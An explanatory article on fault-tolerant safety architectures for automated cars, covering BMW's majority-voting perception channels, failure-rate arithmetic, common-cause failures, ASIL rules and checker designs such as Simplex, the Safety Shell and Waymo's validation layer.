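Majority voting needs two working channels. Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer (2022), in *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems*, modelled a computer with three sensors and three processors that stops working when two sensors or two processors have failed. Without repairs, it eventually becomes less likely to be working than a single sensor and processor. For the processors alone, assuming one failure in 10,000 hours, this happens after about 6,900 hours. A car driven 400 hours a year would take 17 years to reach that point, so the drawback matters little in practice. Designs that need only one working part last longer, but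 Julitz and colleagues reject them because such designs cannot check their inputs by majority comparison.

### A failure target of 5 in 10 million

The paper derives its failure target from a situation it calls a partially blocked lane. In a traffic jam, the vehicle ahead steers around a vehicle stopped between two lanes. If the BMW keeps driving in the middle of its lane, it hits the stopped vehicle.

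The rate of fatal crashes from this situation is the product of four quantities:

λ(fatal) = λ(scenario) × p(failure) × p(collision) × p(death)

In the example, the situation occurs once every 50 operating hours, or 0.02 times an hour. A failure to react always leads to a collision, and one collision in ten is fatal. A car that never reacted would therefore have a fatal crash every 500 hours on average. Werling and colleagues allow this situation a budget of one fatal crash in a billion hours, a tenth of the rate their example gives for human drivers in all situations together. The permitted failure probability is then:

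p(failure) = 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

The car may fail to react in no more than 5 of every 10 million encounters.

To estimate a failure probability from tests, the paper uses a formula that allows for limited data:

p = (failures + 1) / (trials + 2)

The formula assumes that, before any tests, every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A component that passes all 1,000 trials gets an estimate of 1/1002 instead of zero. To reach an estimate of 5 in 10 million, the whole car would have to pass about 2 million encounters in a row. Waiting for them in traffic would take 100 million hours, and staging them on a test track is equally unrealistic.

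### What the vote achieves

Testing the channels separately requires far less data. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that the three channels miss the obstacle. The vote fails if exactly two channels miss it or if all three do. If the misses are independent, the probability is:

p = p₁p₂(1 − p₃) + p₁p₃(1 − p₂) + p₂p₃(1 − p₁) + p₁p₂p₃

This simplifies to:

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

In the paper's example, the channels miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 trials, so their estimates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The three products of pairs add up to 11/1002², and the last term removes 12/1002³:

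p ≈ 0.00001096 − 0.00000001 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Engineers would need about 91,000 trials without a failure to support the same estimate by testing the car as a whole. Voting reduces the data needed by a factor of nearly 100.

The vote still misses the target by a factor of about 22. A misprint can hide this, because when the paper applies the same results to the blocked lane, it gives 1/1002 as 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 1.0 × 10⁻³ and makes the same error for the other two channels. With the misprinted values, the vote would appear to fail about once in 9 million encounters, which would meet the target comfortably.

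Three equally good channels would meet the target if each missed no more than about 4 obstacles in 10,000:

3p² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷, so p ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁴

Each channel would need about 2,450 trials without a failure. One staged encounter can test all three channels, so 2,450 encounters would replace the 2 million needed for the whole car. This is the main attraction of redundancy for AI components. No known training method produces a detector that fails only 5 times in 10 million, but track tests can show that a detector fails less than once in 2,000.

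### When the channels fail together

The calculation assumes that the channels fail independently. Suppose instead that one encounter in 10,000 contains something that makes all three miss the obstacle. This shared cause adds its full probability to the result:

| Channels | Failure from separate causes | Failure from the shared cause | Total compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.11 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 222 times |
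| Just good enough for the target | 0.005 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 201 times |
| Perfect apart from the shared cause | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 200 times |

Improving the individual channels hardly changes the total. The tests would probably not reveal the problem either, because there is a 78 per cent chance that the shared cause never occurs in 2,450 encounters. To show by counting alone that joint failures occur in fewer than 5 of 10 million encounters, engineers would again need 2 million encounters. The saving in test effort therefore depends on assuming that the channels fail independently, an assumption that needs other evidence to support it.

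A single cause that disables every channel is an extreme case, but conditions that only make each channel less reliable can also cause channels to fail together. Suppose 1 per cent of encounters take place in difficult conditions, such as heavy spray, in which each channel misses 5 per cent of obstacles. In all other encounters, each misses 0.05 per cent. Each channel's average miss rate is about 1 in 1,000, so the formula for independent channels gives a vote failure rate of 3 in a million. The actual rate is 73 in a million, even though the misses are independent within each set of conditions.

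Some published arguments for redundant sensing skip this step. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated* (2020) considers two hypothetical independent sensing systems, each as good as a human driver, and calculates that together they would be 50,000 times better. The figures imply that each system has a failure probability of 2 in 100,000. If 5 per cent of those failures were shared, the pair would be only 20 times better than a human. Reliability engineers call this shared fraction the beta factor. Werling and colleagues mention such models but point out that failures are too rare to estimate the parameters well.

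### How BMW's framework looks for shared causes

Werling and colleagues acknowledge that using different sensors reduces common causes of failure but does not eliminate them. In one of their examples, radar and lidar software both sometimes have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from the background. If both miss the object, they outvote the camera, and the car would not brake even if the camera detected the object perfectly. This weakness matters for the failure target because the vehicle blocking the lane is stationary.

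Under the framework, engineers first measure how each channel performs in the specific situation. For a blocked lane, they measure performance on stationary obstacles instead of averaging over all traffic. They then look for conditions that affect detection by listing candidates, such as rain, the obstacle's angle and the car's speed, and staging encounters with different combinations of them.

The choice of combinations to test can affect which influences are found. In the paper's artificial data, the angle of the obstacle had no effect at low speed but a strong effect at high speed. A plan that changed one condition at a time, starting from low values, missed this effect in 100 tests, while a plan that covered all 16 combinations found it in 96. The paper also recommends keeping a weak influence in the analysis if it affects several channels, because even a small shared effect can weaken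 the vote.

Next, the engineers connect the conditions, detection distances, braking and injuries in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities influence which others, with a probability distribution for each. Rain, for example, can shorten the detection distance and make the road slippery. Treating these two effects as unrelated would underestimate how often a late detection coincides with a long stopping distance.

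The engineers then simulate many encounters. For the blocked lane, 100,000 encounters gave a 5.6 in 100,000 probability of a severe or fatal injury, or 1.1 injuries per million operating hours. In the example, human drivers cause 0.15 such injuries per million hours across all situations. Even with three channels and a vote, this one situation produced more than seven times the total risk allowed for the car.

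In the simulation, most of the risk came from the car's speed. At higher speeds, all three channels detected the obstacle later and the car needed more room to stop. The engineers in the example could not shorten the delay in the sensor channels, because it filters out false alarms, and a lower top speed would have made the function much less useful. Fleet data showed that the blocking vehicles came from congested neighbouring lanes, so the engineers limited how much faster the car could travel than the traffic beside it. This limit reduces the shared cause and doesn't require better neural networks.

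The framework can account only for causes that someone has identified. In the paper's model of one sensor, the chosen conditions explained about half of the variation in detection distance (on a logarithmic scale), and the model treated the rest as independent noise. An unknown condition that affected several sensors could be hidden in that noise. For complete misses, which are rarer still, the paper's main argument for independence is that the sensors and training data differ.

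### How different the channels need to be

Identical copies of a network miss the same obstacles, so *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recommends using models with different designs or training data. In the BMW paper's example, developers train separate radar, lidar and camera trackers on independent datasets. They also check the training and evaluation tools for errors that could affect the vehicle.

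Independent datasets prevent the channels from learning the same accidental patterns from one set of recordings, but they don't help with an object that is missing from every dataset. If none of the recording cars ever passed an overturned trailer, all three networks may have trouble with one. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021) warns that developers cannot assume neural networks are independent, even when they use different sources of data. Its findings don't apply directly to a combination of camera, lidar and radar, whose physical differences are greater.

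Voting can still prevent many failures when errors overlap. In an experiment with conventional software, reported in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write 48 versions of a program from one specification and ran them on a million random inputs. On average, a single version failed 387 times and a majority vote among three versions failed 131 times. Voting thus removed two thirds of the failures, but if the versions had failed independently, the average vote would have failed less than once. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Pedestrian detection has no complete specification, so redundant detectors may also share failures.

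Problems outside the networks can also cause errors despite the use of different sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes calibration faults that shift the estimated positions of objects while every sensor appears healthy, and software faults that freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines it. BMW's example channels also use a lane estimate and the car's measured speed. The example leaves out uncertainty in both, although a wrong lane estimate could place the obstacle outside the car's path in more than one channel.

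Julitz and colleagues report that hardware designs with a single control unit have higher calculated reliability, but designs with several units resist common-cause failures better because the units can differ.

The number of sensors is therefore a poor measure of safety. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) argues for judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers, and notes that perception can be adequate overall but insufficient in one area around the vehicle. A camera may contribute little on a dark road, in which case a two-out-of-three vote requires both lidar and radar to detect the obstacle. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) adds that a car with redundant perception paths must still determine which one is correct. Majority voting resolves every disagreement between them, but sometimes in favor of the wrong path.

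### Why the channels keep their ASIL

In the paper's example, the requirement to avoid hitting the vehicle blocking the lane is rated ASIL B. Werling and colleagues conclude that ISO 26262 does not allow developers to use ASIL decomposition to build each channel to a lower grade, even though one faulty channel cannot control the brakes. The standard requires each element to be sufficiently independent and to meet the original safety requirement by itself. A neural network that misses one obstacle in 1,000 does not reliably avoid the collision alone, so all three channels have to stay at ASIL B.

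This limits decomposition for AI components in general, because the uncertainty that makes redundancy necessary also prevents developers from using that redundancy to lower the ASIL. The same argument would apply to a camera path and a radar path that split a requirement to avoid false braking, if either path sometimes mistakes a clear road for an obstacle.

The rule makes sense because a voter protects against an occasional miss in one channel only while the other two are working. Suppose three channels just meet the target, each missing about 4 obstacles in 10,000. If a software fault silently disables one of them, the car brakes only when both of the others detect the obstacle. The failure probability then rises to about 8 in 10,000, roughly 1,600 times the target.

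However, the same arithmetic suggests that the rule is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose each channel is silently disabled in one encounter in 50,000, independently of the others and of driving conditions. This adds:

3 × (1/50,000) × (8.2/10,000) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸

That is only a tenth of the target, but a fault that stopped the whole car from reacting would have to be at least 40 times rarer to fit within it. Werling and colleagues propose that a revised standard could allow a numerical analysis of how software faults combine with performance limits, but they concede that this would require assumptions the industry has not yet agreed on. Estimating how often software contains a hidden fault is especially hard, and they note that there is no widely accepted statistical method for it.

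The paper also criticises how ISO 26262 derives the ASIL. The general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 links its four integrity levels to failure rates. In the blocked-lane example, the target allows one failure to react in 100 million operating hours, on the border between IEC 61508's two strictest levels. ISO 26262 sorts its three factors into broad classes and arrives only at ASIL B. The paper suggests linking ASILs to failure probabilities as well. There appears to be no published reply to either argument.

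A lower grade can also be legitimate because the risk is lower. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier BMW design with a main channel and a fallback channel, each with its own sensors, steering and brakes. Preventing a collision is an ASIL D requirement in normal driving but ASIL B in fallback mode, because the car slows down, which limits the risk. The logic that switches between the channels has to meet ASIL D and finish within 200 milliseconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 3.3 metres.

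Schmid and colleagues checked the switching logic with a model checker, a program that searches a design's possible states for violations of its requirements. They limited the combinations of failures and the depth of the search to keep the task manageable. They found problems that other analyses would have overlooked. The method suits an arbiter because an arbiter has a limited number of states and an exact specification.

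### The product after its release

BMW's framework also covers cars already on the road. A dedicated team works around the clock to examine every emergency stop manoeuvre in the customer fleet, and BMW can switch the function off on stretches of road where unexpected incidents cluster. Werling and colleagues report that the system was operating within expected norms in March 2025, but they give no crash rates or hours of use.

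Accident statistics from such a fleet could hardly confirm the risk estimate. At the human rate used in the example, a severe or fatal injury occurs about once in 6.7 million hours. A thousand cars that each used the function for 100 hours a year would take 67 years to accumulate that many hours. The safety case for a product of this size therefore has to rely on the model, the track tests and the evidence about shared causes.

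The fleet also stopped growing sooner than BMW had planned. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* announced the function for cars built from March 2024, only in Germany and for 6,000 euros. In February 2026, electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* reported that BMW would drop it from the revised 7 Series that spring, and BMW confirmed this in March. According to BMWBLOG, the company said demand was too low to make the function profitable, and replaced it with a Level 2 system that requires the driver to watch the road. The Level 3 function did not work in rain, at roadworks or below 3°C. These limits reduced the risk but also made the function less valuable to buyers.

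BMW cited commercial reasons and no safety problem. In late November 2026, Padeanu (2026) reported in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that the function was still unavailable in the revised 7 Series but that BMW was continuing to develop it.

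## Where to put the checker: designs compared

BMW's three safety channels have equal votes, but in many other designs one complex channel drives the car and a separate checker accepts or rejects its output. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) describes two engineering traditions behind such designs: keeping safety-critical parts simple, and adding heavy redundancy where a system must keep working, as in aircraft. An automated car needs both, because its driving software is too complex to verify fully and stopping is not always safe. The designs differ mainly in which perception the checker uses and what the car does after a rejection.

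### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture has three parts. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, is designed for comfort and progress as well as safety. A baseline controller follows simple rules that engineers can verify, and a decision module switches between the two.

Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, applied this design to a car that has to pull over and stop at a set point on the hard shoulder. In the last stage of the manoeuvre, the baseline controller can stop in time if:

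D ≥ v² / 2b

Here D is the distance to the stopping point, v the car's speed and b its deceleration under comfortable braking. If the decision module waited until this condition failed, the car could no longer stop comfortably in time. The module therefore calculates where the car would be after two more control cycles at full acceleration, and switches to the baseline controller if the condition would no longer hold. At 50 km/h, with b at 3 m/s², the car needs 32 metres to stop. With cycles of 0.1 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², the module would switch about 37 metres before the stopping point.

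Kobayashi and colleagues derived the switching condition while proving the design correct in Event-B, a method for building a mathematical model in steps and checking each step. The proof treats the advanced controller as a black box that can do anything within the limits of the model, such as the car's maximum acceleration. It takes the car's position and speed as given and assumes that other vehicles keep a constant speed. It does not cover perception errors, such as missing a pedestrian on the hard shoulder.

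### Adding a fallback to doer/checker

In a doer/checker design, the checker examines the path that the doer proposes, for example by comparing the distance to each object with a safe minimum. It can only block that path or limit the commands that reach the steering and brakes. It cannot plan a path of its own, so the basic design suits slow vehicles in controlled surroundings.

Doer/checker/fallback adds a second planner. TrustMotion's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes a version by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz. The main system and the fallback both produce driving commands in every cycle, and a monitor checks both. A decision system forwards the main system's commands if the monitor approves them, and the fallback's otherwise.

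According to Drago and colleagues, the monitor has its own model of the surroundings. It also checks that the decision system received the same commands as the monitor, because a broken planner could send safe commands to the monitor and dangerous ones to the decision system. The decision system consists of two identical, simple units, so the failure of one does not disable it. If the fallback fails, the main system ends normal driving and plans only manoeuvres that bring the car to a safe stop.

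TrustMotion reports that an exhaustive search of possible failures showed this design to be safe. Wilfried Steiner, who wrote the page, works for the technology group TTTech, which offers such analyses to clients. The search covers how the failure of one unit affects the others, but not how often a working monitor would approve a path towards a pedestrian it had not detected.

### The Safety Shell and its switching rule

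Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety Shell*, argue that a simple fallback may not be able to handle situations in which the main system fails. A fallback that can only brake may stop the car in the fast lane of a motorway or on a railway crossing. Their Safety Shell instead runs two or more complete channels, each able to continue the journey, and uses emergency braking only when none offers a safe path.

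The arbiter checks every channel's path against every channel's model of the surroundings. For each moment up to a few seconds ahead, it calculates a risk:

R = Σ (probability of an event × severity of the event)

The events include collisions and leaving the lane. If the risk reaches a set threshold in any of the models, the arbiter calculates the last safe intervention time. This is how much longer the car could follow the path and still avoid the danger by emergency braking. The arbiter then applies three rules every 0.1 seconds, with these settings in the experiments:

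1. If a more preferred channel has a safe path, switch to it, provided that at least 2 seconds have passed since the last switch. A path counts as safe if it needs no emergency braking within the next 1.9 seconds.
2. If the current path is becoming dangerous, wait until the time left falls to the "consideration time" of a channel with a safe path, then switch to that channel. The consideration times were 1.8, 1.5 and 1.0 seconds for the first, second and third channels.
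3. If no channel has a safe path and only 0.4 seconds are left, brake as hard as possible.

Engineers can estimate a consideration time from how hard they want the replacement channel to brake:

t = (v / 2) × (1/a − 1/a(max))

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a channel that should brake at no more than 3.5 m/s² needs control 1.6 seconds before the last moment when emergency braking at 8 m/s² would still be safe. If the channel may brake at up to 4.5 m/s², it needs control 1 second before that moment.

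In one simulated example, the first channel placed a pedestrian well away from the road, but the second correctly placed them at its edge and predicted a crossing. The first channel's path had 1.6 seconds left, so the arbiter gave that channel another cycle to correct itself. When the time fell to 1.5 seconds, the arbiter switched to the second channel, and the car continued without emergency braking.

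Uber's action suppression also delayed a response in case the alarm was false, but it waited a fixed one second after the emergency had already begun. The Safety Shell waits only while it calculates that the car can still brake in time. That calculation can be wrong, for example if a pedestrian starts to run.

### Seven tests with a faulty first channel

Hanselaar and colleagues compared the Safety Shell with four other designs in simulation:

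- The single channel had no checker.
- The braking-fallback design checked the main path against a second model of the surroundings. After a rejection, it braked to a stop and did not resume.
- The shared-free-space design let the main planner use only space that both models reported as free. It had a similar fallback.
- The command-limits design used two extra models of the surroundings. It calculated minimum safety distances from the movement of the car and nearby objects, and overrode any command that broke them, usually by braking.

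In seven tests, the first channel had a fault throughout the run. It mispredicted a merging vehicle (test 1), missed a pedestrian or an oncoming vehicle (tests 2 and 3), put a pedestrian in the wrong place (tests 4 and 5), or planned a dangerous path despite correct perception (tests 6 and 7). The researchers ran each test at 18 speeds between 29 and 90 km/h. The last four columns show how often the car reached its destination in a reasonable time.

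| Design | Collisions | Test 1 | Tests 2 and 3 | Tests 4 and 5 | Tests 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 78% in test 1, 100% in the others | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Braking fallback | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shared free space | 0% | Not tested | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Command limits | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Safety Shell, two or three channels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

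In these tests, every design with a checker prevented all the collisions, so the choice between them affected only whether the car could continue and how comfortable the ride was. The Safety Shell avoided emergency braking in tests 2 to 7, and in test 1 at speeds below 36 km/h. The other designs braked hard whenever they had to use their fallback or override a command.

With the braking-fallback design, the car never reached its destination because the second model of its surroundings could reject a path but had no planner to propose a better one. With shared free space, the main planner received information about objects it had missed and steered around them, but when the planner was faulty, the car could only brake. With command limits, the car failed tests 2 and 7, where a pedestrian was walking along its lane. It braked and avoided hitting the pedestrian, but stayed behind because its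 only planner either had no information about the pedestrian or planned badly. In the same situations, the Safety Shell switched to a second planner that could plan a path around the pedestrian.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates this advantage. The braking-fallback design scored zero partly because it had no rule for resuming after a stop. In a later test, the two-channel Safety Shell braked for a merging vehicle and then continued. Hanselaar and colleagues acknowledge that engineers could give the other designs a similar ability. The fallback in Kopetz's design is also more capable than the simulated one, since it can plan a manoeuvre to a safe place.

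The simulation made the task easier for all the checkers because, apart from the inserted faults, every channel correctly predicted the movement of every object for up to three seconds. Real checkers often use a simpler model of the surroundings than the main channel, so they would probably make more mistakes than the simulated ones. The researchers set the risk threshold by the experimenter's own sense of unreasonable risk, and they consider the simulated planners too rudimentary for more than relative conclusions about comfort. The Safety Shell also needs at least two complete planners, and the study does not compare costs.

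### When the checker shares the doer's errors

A common objection to doer/checker designs is that a checker using the doer's perception will miss whatever the doer misses. If the object list omits a pedestrian, a path through that person passes every distance check. Hanselaar and colleagues make the same point about planners with formal safety proofs, which guarantee safety only with respect to the objects perception detected.

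They also repeated the seven tests with the same fault in the first two channels, much like having a checker that uses the doer's perception. When both channels missed or misplaced an object, the braking-fallback, shared-free-space and two-channel Safety Shell designs crashed in every run. When the fault was in the planning, all three avoided every collision because their perception was still correct.

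The objection is therefore right about perception errors, but a checker with shared perception is still useful against bad planning. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 2,500 cases from 2021 in which a test vehicle in California stopped driving itself, along with ten hours of road-test videos. In both sources, the most frequent errors were in the model of the surroundings and in motion planning.

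In the repeated tests, a third channel without the fault prevented the collisions. The three-channel Safety Shell had no collisions and reached its destination in every run except one, a 90 km/h scenario for which its third channel's 50 km/h limit made it too slow. Command limits with a third model of the surroundings also prevented every collision, but the car still got stuck behind pedestrians in its lane.

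A third channel does not help if it has the same fault, and Hanselaar and colleagues know of no method for measuring how different two channels are. A separate checker can also fail if it detects an object too late. In runs where the first channel never detected an object and the second detected it between 0.1 and 1.1 seconds before impact, all the two-channel designs had collisions. The Safety Shell had fewer than the braking-fallback design because it could brake along the second channel's path, which steered away from the object.

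### Daruma: do different systems fail at different times?

Fu and colleagues tested whether independently developed systems make different mistakes. They gave the same simulated traffic to Apollo 5.0, Autoware.Auto and openpilot, a driver-assistance system from comma.ai. A script controlled the car, so the systems processed the scene without affecting it.

Of the 42 errors the researchers found, 23 were missed objects. Apollo missed 2, Autoware.Auto missed 4 and openpilot missed 17. A weaker system can sometimes compensate for a stronger one's errors. Apollo performed best overall, but it detected one fast cyclist only after the bicycle had crossed the car's path, while Autoware.Auto tracked the cyclist earlier. Apollo also overestimated the size of a vehicle ahead that Autoware.Auto measured correctly.

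These examples do not show how often all three systems fail together, which determines how much protection the combination gives. Conditions were also favourable, with clear weather and green lights throughout. In the simulator's standard setup, Apollo used only lidar to detect objects, so the test may not reflect what it can do with all its sensors.

Based on these results, Fu and colleagues proposed Daruma, a general pattern that includes the kind of comparison the Safety Shell makes. With three channels, Daruma checks each of three paths against each of three models of the surroundings. It combines the results with reports from ordinary fault monitors to give each channel a safety score, and an arbiter uses the scores to choose which channel drives. Fu and colleagues left testing of Daruma itself to future work.

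They also give an example in which a majority vote on paths would choose badly. Two of three channels detect a child crossing the road, but only one of those plans to stop. The other two channels plan to drive on, so they win the vote. Checking their paths against all three channels' models would reveal the danger. BMW's vote would also handle this case, because two detections would produce two braking requests.

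*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* proposes a design that includes a direct comparison of the channels' object lists. Hanselaar and colleagues warn that different perception systems disagree about many details that do not affect safety, and that each disagreement could stop the car. Checking the channels' paths instead avoids many of these stops. For example, if one path passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, both can be safe.

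### Missed dangers and false alarms

Any checker that compares a risk estimate with a threshold can make the error of accepting a dangerous path or rejecting a safe one. Lowering the threshold makes the first error less frequent and the second more frequent.

Suppose a doer proposes 100,000 paths, of which 100 are dangerous. A strict checker rejects 98 per cent of the dangerous paths and 1 per cent of the safe ones. With a higher threshold for rejection, it rejects 80 per cent of the dangerous paths and 0.02 per cent of the safe ones.

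| Threshold | Dangerous paths accepted | Safe paths rejected | Share of rejections that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (strict) | 2 | 999 | 9% |
| High (lenient) | 20 | 20 | 80% |

The better threshold depends on what happens after a rejection. Let h be the probability that an unnecessary intervention causes a crash, for example because the car behind cannot stop in time. If every accepted dangerous path leads to a crash and every justified rejection prevents one, the expected number of crashes is:

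strict: 2 + 999h

lenient: 20 + 20h

The strict and lenient checkers lead to the same number of crashes when h, the chance that an unnecessary stop or switch causes a crash, is about 1 in 54. If the fallback is a hard stop on a busy motorway and h is 1 in 40, the strict checker leads to about 27 crashes and the lenient one to about 20.5. If the car can switch smoothly to another channel and h is only 1 in 10,000, the strict checker leads to about 2.1 crashes and the lenient one to about 20. A safer fallback therefore lets engineers set a stricter threshold.

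Hanselaar and colleagues tested how the designs respond to false alarms by making the second channel detect a pedestrian who did not exist. With the braking-fallback design, the car braked at 8 m/s² and never reached its destination. With the command-limits design, the car braked just as hard and never arrived when the false pedestrian was in its lane, but it arrived in 89 per cent of runs when the pedestrian was crossing a junction.

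Cars using the Safety Shell and shared-free-space designs arrived every time. With the false pedestrian in the lane, their peak braking averaged only 0.2 and 0.6 m/s². At the junction it averaged about 3.5 m/s², but a car with no checker also braked about that hard to make the turn. Shared free space also has a drawback. The planner has to avoid every false object that either perception system reports, so the car drives more cautiously.

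### The Autonomous working group

The Autonomous is an industry network that TTTech Auto started in 2019. Its safety and architecture working group compared designs from the research literature and companies, and published its first report in late 2023. Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) summarises the evaluation, which used six criteria: availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, cybersecurity, and safety of the intended functionality (the subject of ISO 21448).

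The group sorted the designs into three families. Monolithic designs have a single computing channel. Symmetric designs have several channels that do the same job, usually with a voter. Asymmetric designs give their parts different jobs, such as driving, checking and stopping safely. The group found that the designs best suited to its reference use case shared the doer/checker/fallback pattern, which keeps the system available after a failure and makes ASIL decomposition effective.

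Drago and colleagues explain that in the symmetric family, channels with different software can produce different paths even when all of them work correctly. If no two paths are similar enough, the voters have no majority and the car carries out a stored stopping manoeuvre. Doer/checker/fallback avoids this because the monitor only checks whether each path is safe.

The benefit for ASIL decomposition is less certain if the checker uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. Werling and colleagues concluded that BMW's safety channels could not use decomposition because none of them reliably met the safety requirement alone, and the same reasoning would apply to a checker that sometimes misses a pedestrian. The evaluation was qualitative, so it does not measure how much safer the preferred designs are. TTTech had a commercial interest in the subject, although the group's members came from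 industry and academia.

The working group and the Safety Shell paper give different weight to simplicity. A fallback that only has to bring the car to a safe place is easier to verify than a second complete driving system. But the simpler fallback interrupts the journey more often, and each unnecessary stop carries some risk.

### SafeDSE: which processor core runs the checker

Engineers also have to choose which hardware the checker runs on. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) presents a tool that chooses safety patterns, processor cores and a schedule together. A checker on the same core as the doer can still catch some of the doer's programming mistakes, because it uses a different algorithm, but a hardware fault in that core can disable both. Covering random hardware faults requires running the checker on another core. To cover both programming mistakes and random hardware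 faults, the tool requires that core to be of a different type.

A checker also affects how often the doer can run. Suppose a planner needs 60 milliseconds to produce a path and must wait for that path to be checked before it starts on the next. If a full copy of the planner does the checking, the cycle takes at least 120 milliseconds. A checker that needs 30 per cent of the planner's time, the figure Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki assume, reduces this to 78 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 0.6 metres in the 42 milliseconds saved.

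The tests used nine versions of speech-processing and image-processing programs and compared the tool with four rules that chose the safety pattern before assigning software to cores. Two of these rules often chose a full duplicate, and with tight time limits they failed to produce a workable design in six of the nine cases. In the speech program, a duplicate needed a cycle of at least 340 time units, while the fastest design needed 235. A third rule minimised the added computing time. Its designs always met the time limits in the main tests but cost up to 31 per cent more than the best design. The tool, which makes all the choices together, always found a workable design at the lowest cost.

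Letting each verdict arrive one cycle later removed part of the timing problem. Every rule then produced a workable design, but a detected fault could affect the output for longer. In a car, engineers would have to check whether the fallback could still act in time.

Using fewer cores sometimes cost more. One version of the speech program cost 3,349 units on five cores and 5,506 on two. With fewer cores, less critical software had to share a core with more critical software, so developers had to build both to the stricter standard. The prices are illustrative and the programs do not drive cars, so the percentages may not apply to vehicles.

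SafeDSE also generates a safety argument for each design. A separate program verifies the solution, and its checks support between 49 and 62 per cent of the argument's end points. These checks can confirm, for example, that the doer and checker run on different cores and that the schedule meets its time limit. The tool leaves the rest for engineers to support, including the claim that the checker is effective against the doer's errors.

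## Large driving models with a separate check: Waymo and NVIDIA

Most designs for checking a learned driving system assume the checker is much simpler than the system it checks. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009 and now runs driverless taxis in several US cities, uses a separate check on a large learned model but describes the check as AI too. NVIDIA pairs its driving model with a second, more conventional driving system. Tesla and Wayve argue for leaving the whole task to one model.

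### From many modules to a few large models

In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads its onboard software, recalls that the industry's early designs used separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and notice when a light turned green. He calls the result "modular spaghetti" and says it became unmaintainable at scale. The post doesn't describe particular failures, but Apollo's 28 interdependent models illustrate the problem. Waymo moved to fewer, larger models, which learn from data what matters in a scene instead of relying on engineers' assumptions.

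Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three main parts:

- The Sensor Fusion Encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs a list of objects and also embeddings, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning the model has learned.
- The Driving VLM, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from camera data. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, it can prompt the car to turn around.
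- The World Decoder takes the output of both. It predicts what other road users will do, produces a map, generates paths for the car and produces signals for checking those paths.

The vision-language model is too slow to control the car directly, so it only supplies hints. The full versions of these models are also too big to run in a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to imitate them.

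Waymo trains the parts together, so an error in the final path can lead to adjustments as far back as the sensor encoder. This should reduce mismatches between the parts. The embeddings can also preserve uncertainty that a list of objects would drop, such as the possibility that a shape beside a van is a person. Waymo keeps the object list as well, because its checker and simulator use it. The system is therefore neither modular in Apollo's sense nor a single opaque model. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* makes a similar point about the supposed gap between the two companies.

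When a system describes a scene with both embeddings and an object list, an engineer who reads only the list could misjudge why the car acted as it did. The embeddings may contain evidence of a pedestrian who is missing from the list, or the list may include a pedestrian who has little effect on the planner's output.

### A checker that is itself AI

Waymo's validation layer monitors every path the driving model proposes. Thirumalai describes it as a separate, "AI-based" safety system that checks paths against physical constraints and traffic laws, using techniques such as reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI". If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Thirumalai told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car cannot reload after a mistake.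 This is a good reason to check a learned driving model, but the same concern applies to a validation layer that also relies on learning.

How much this weakens the safety argument depends on what information each check needs. Some checks need only the path. For example, a car taking a bend with a radius of 30 metres at 50 km/h would need a sideways acceleration of v²/r, or about 6.4 m/s². If the limit is 4 m/s², a few lines of code can reject the path, and engineers can prove that code correct. A speed-limit check also needs a map and the car's position. A check for collisions with pedestrians needs perception, which engineers cannot verify in this way.

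The checker's guarantees also depend on how its learned and fixed parts combine. If fixed rules reject some paths and a learned model can only reject more, adding the model cannot make the checker accept a path that the rules alone would have rejected, so the only errors it can add are false alarms. If the model can overrule the rules, or replaces them, engineers lose that guarantee and have to rely on test results. Waymo's phrases "hard physics-based constraints" and "hard backstop" suggest that some fixed rules cannot be overruled, but Waymo doesn't state this.

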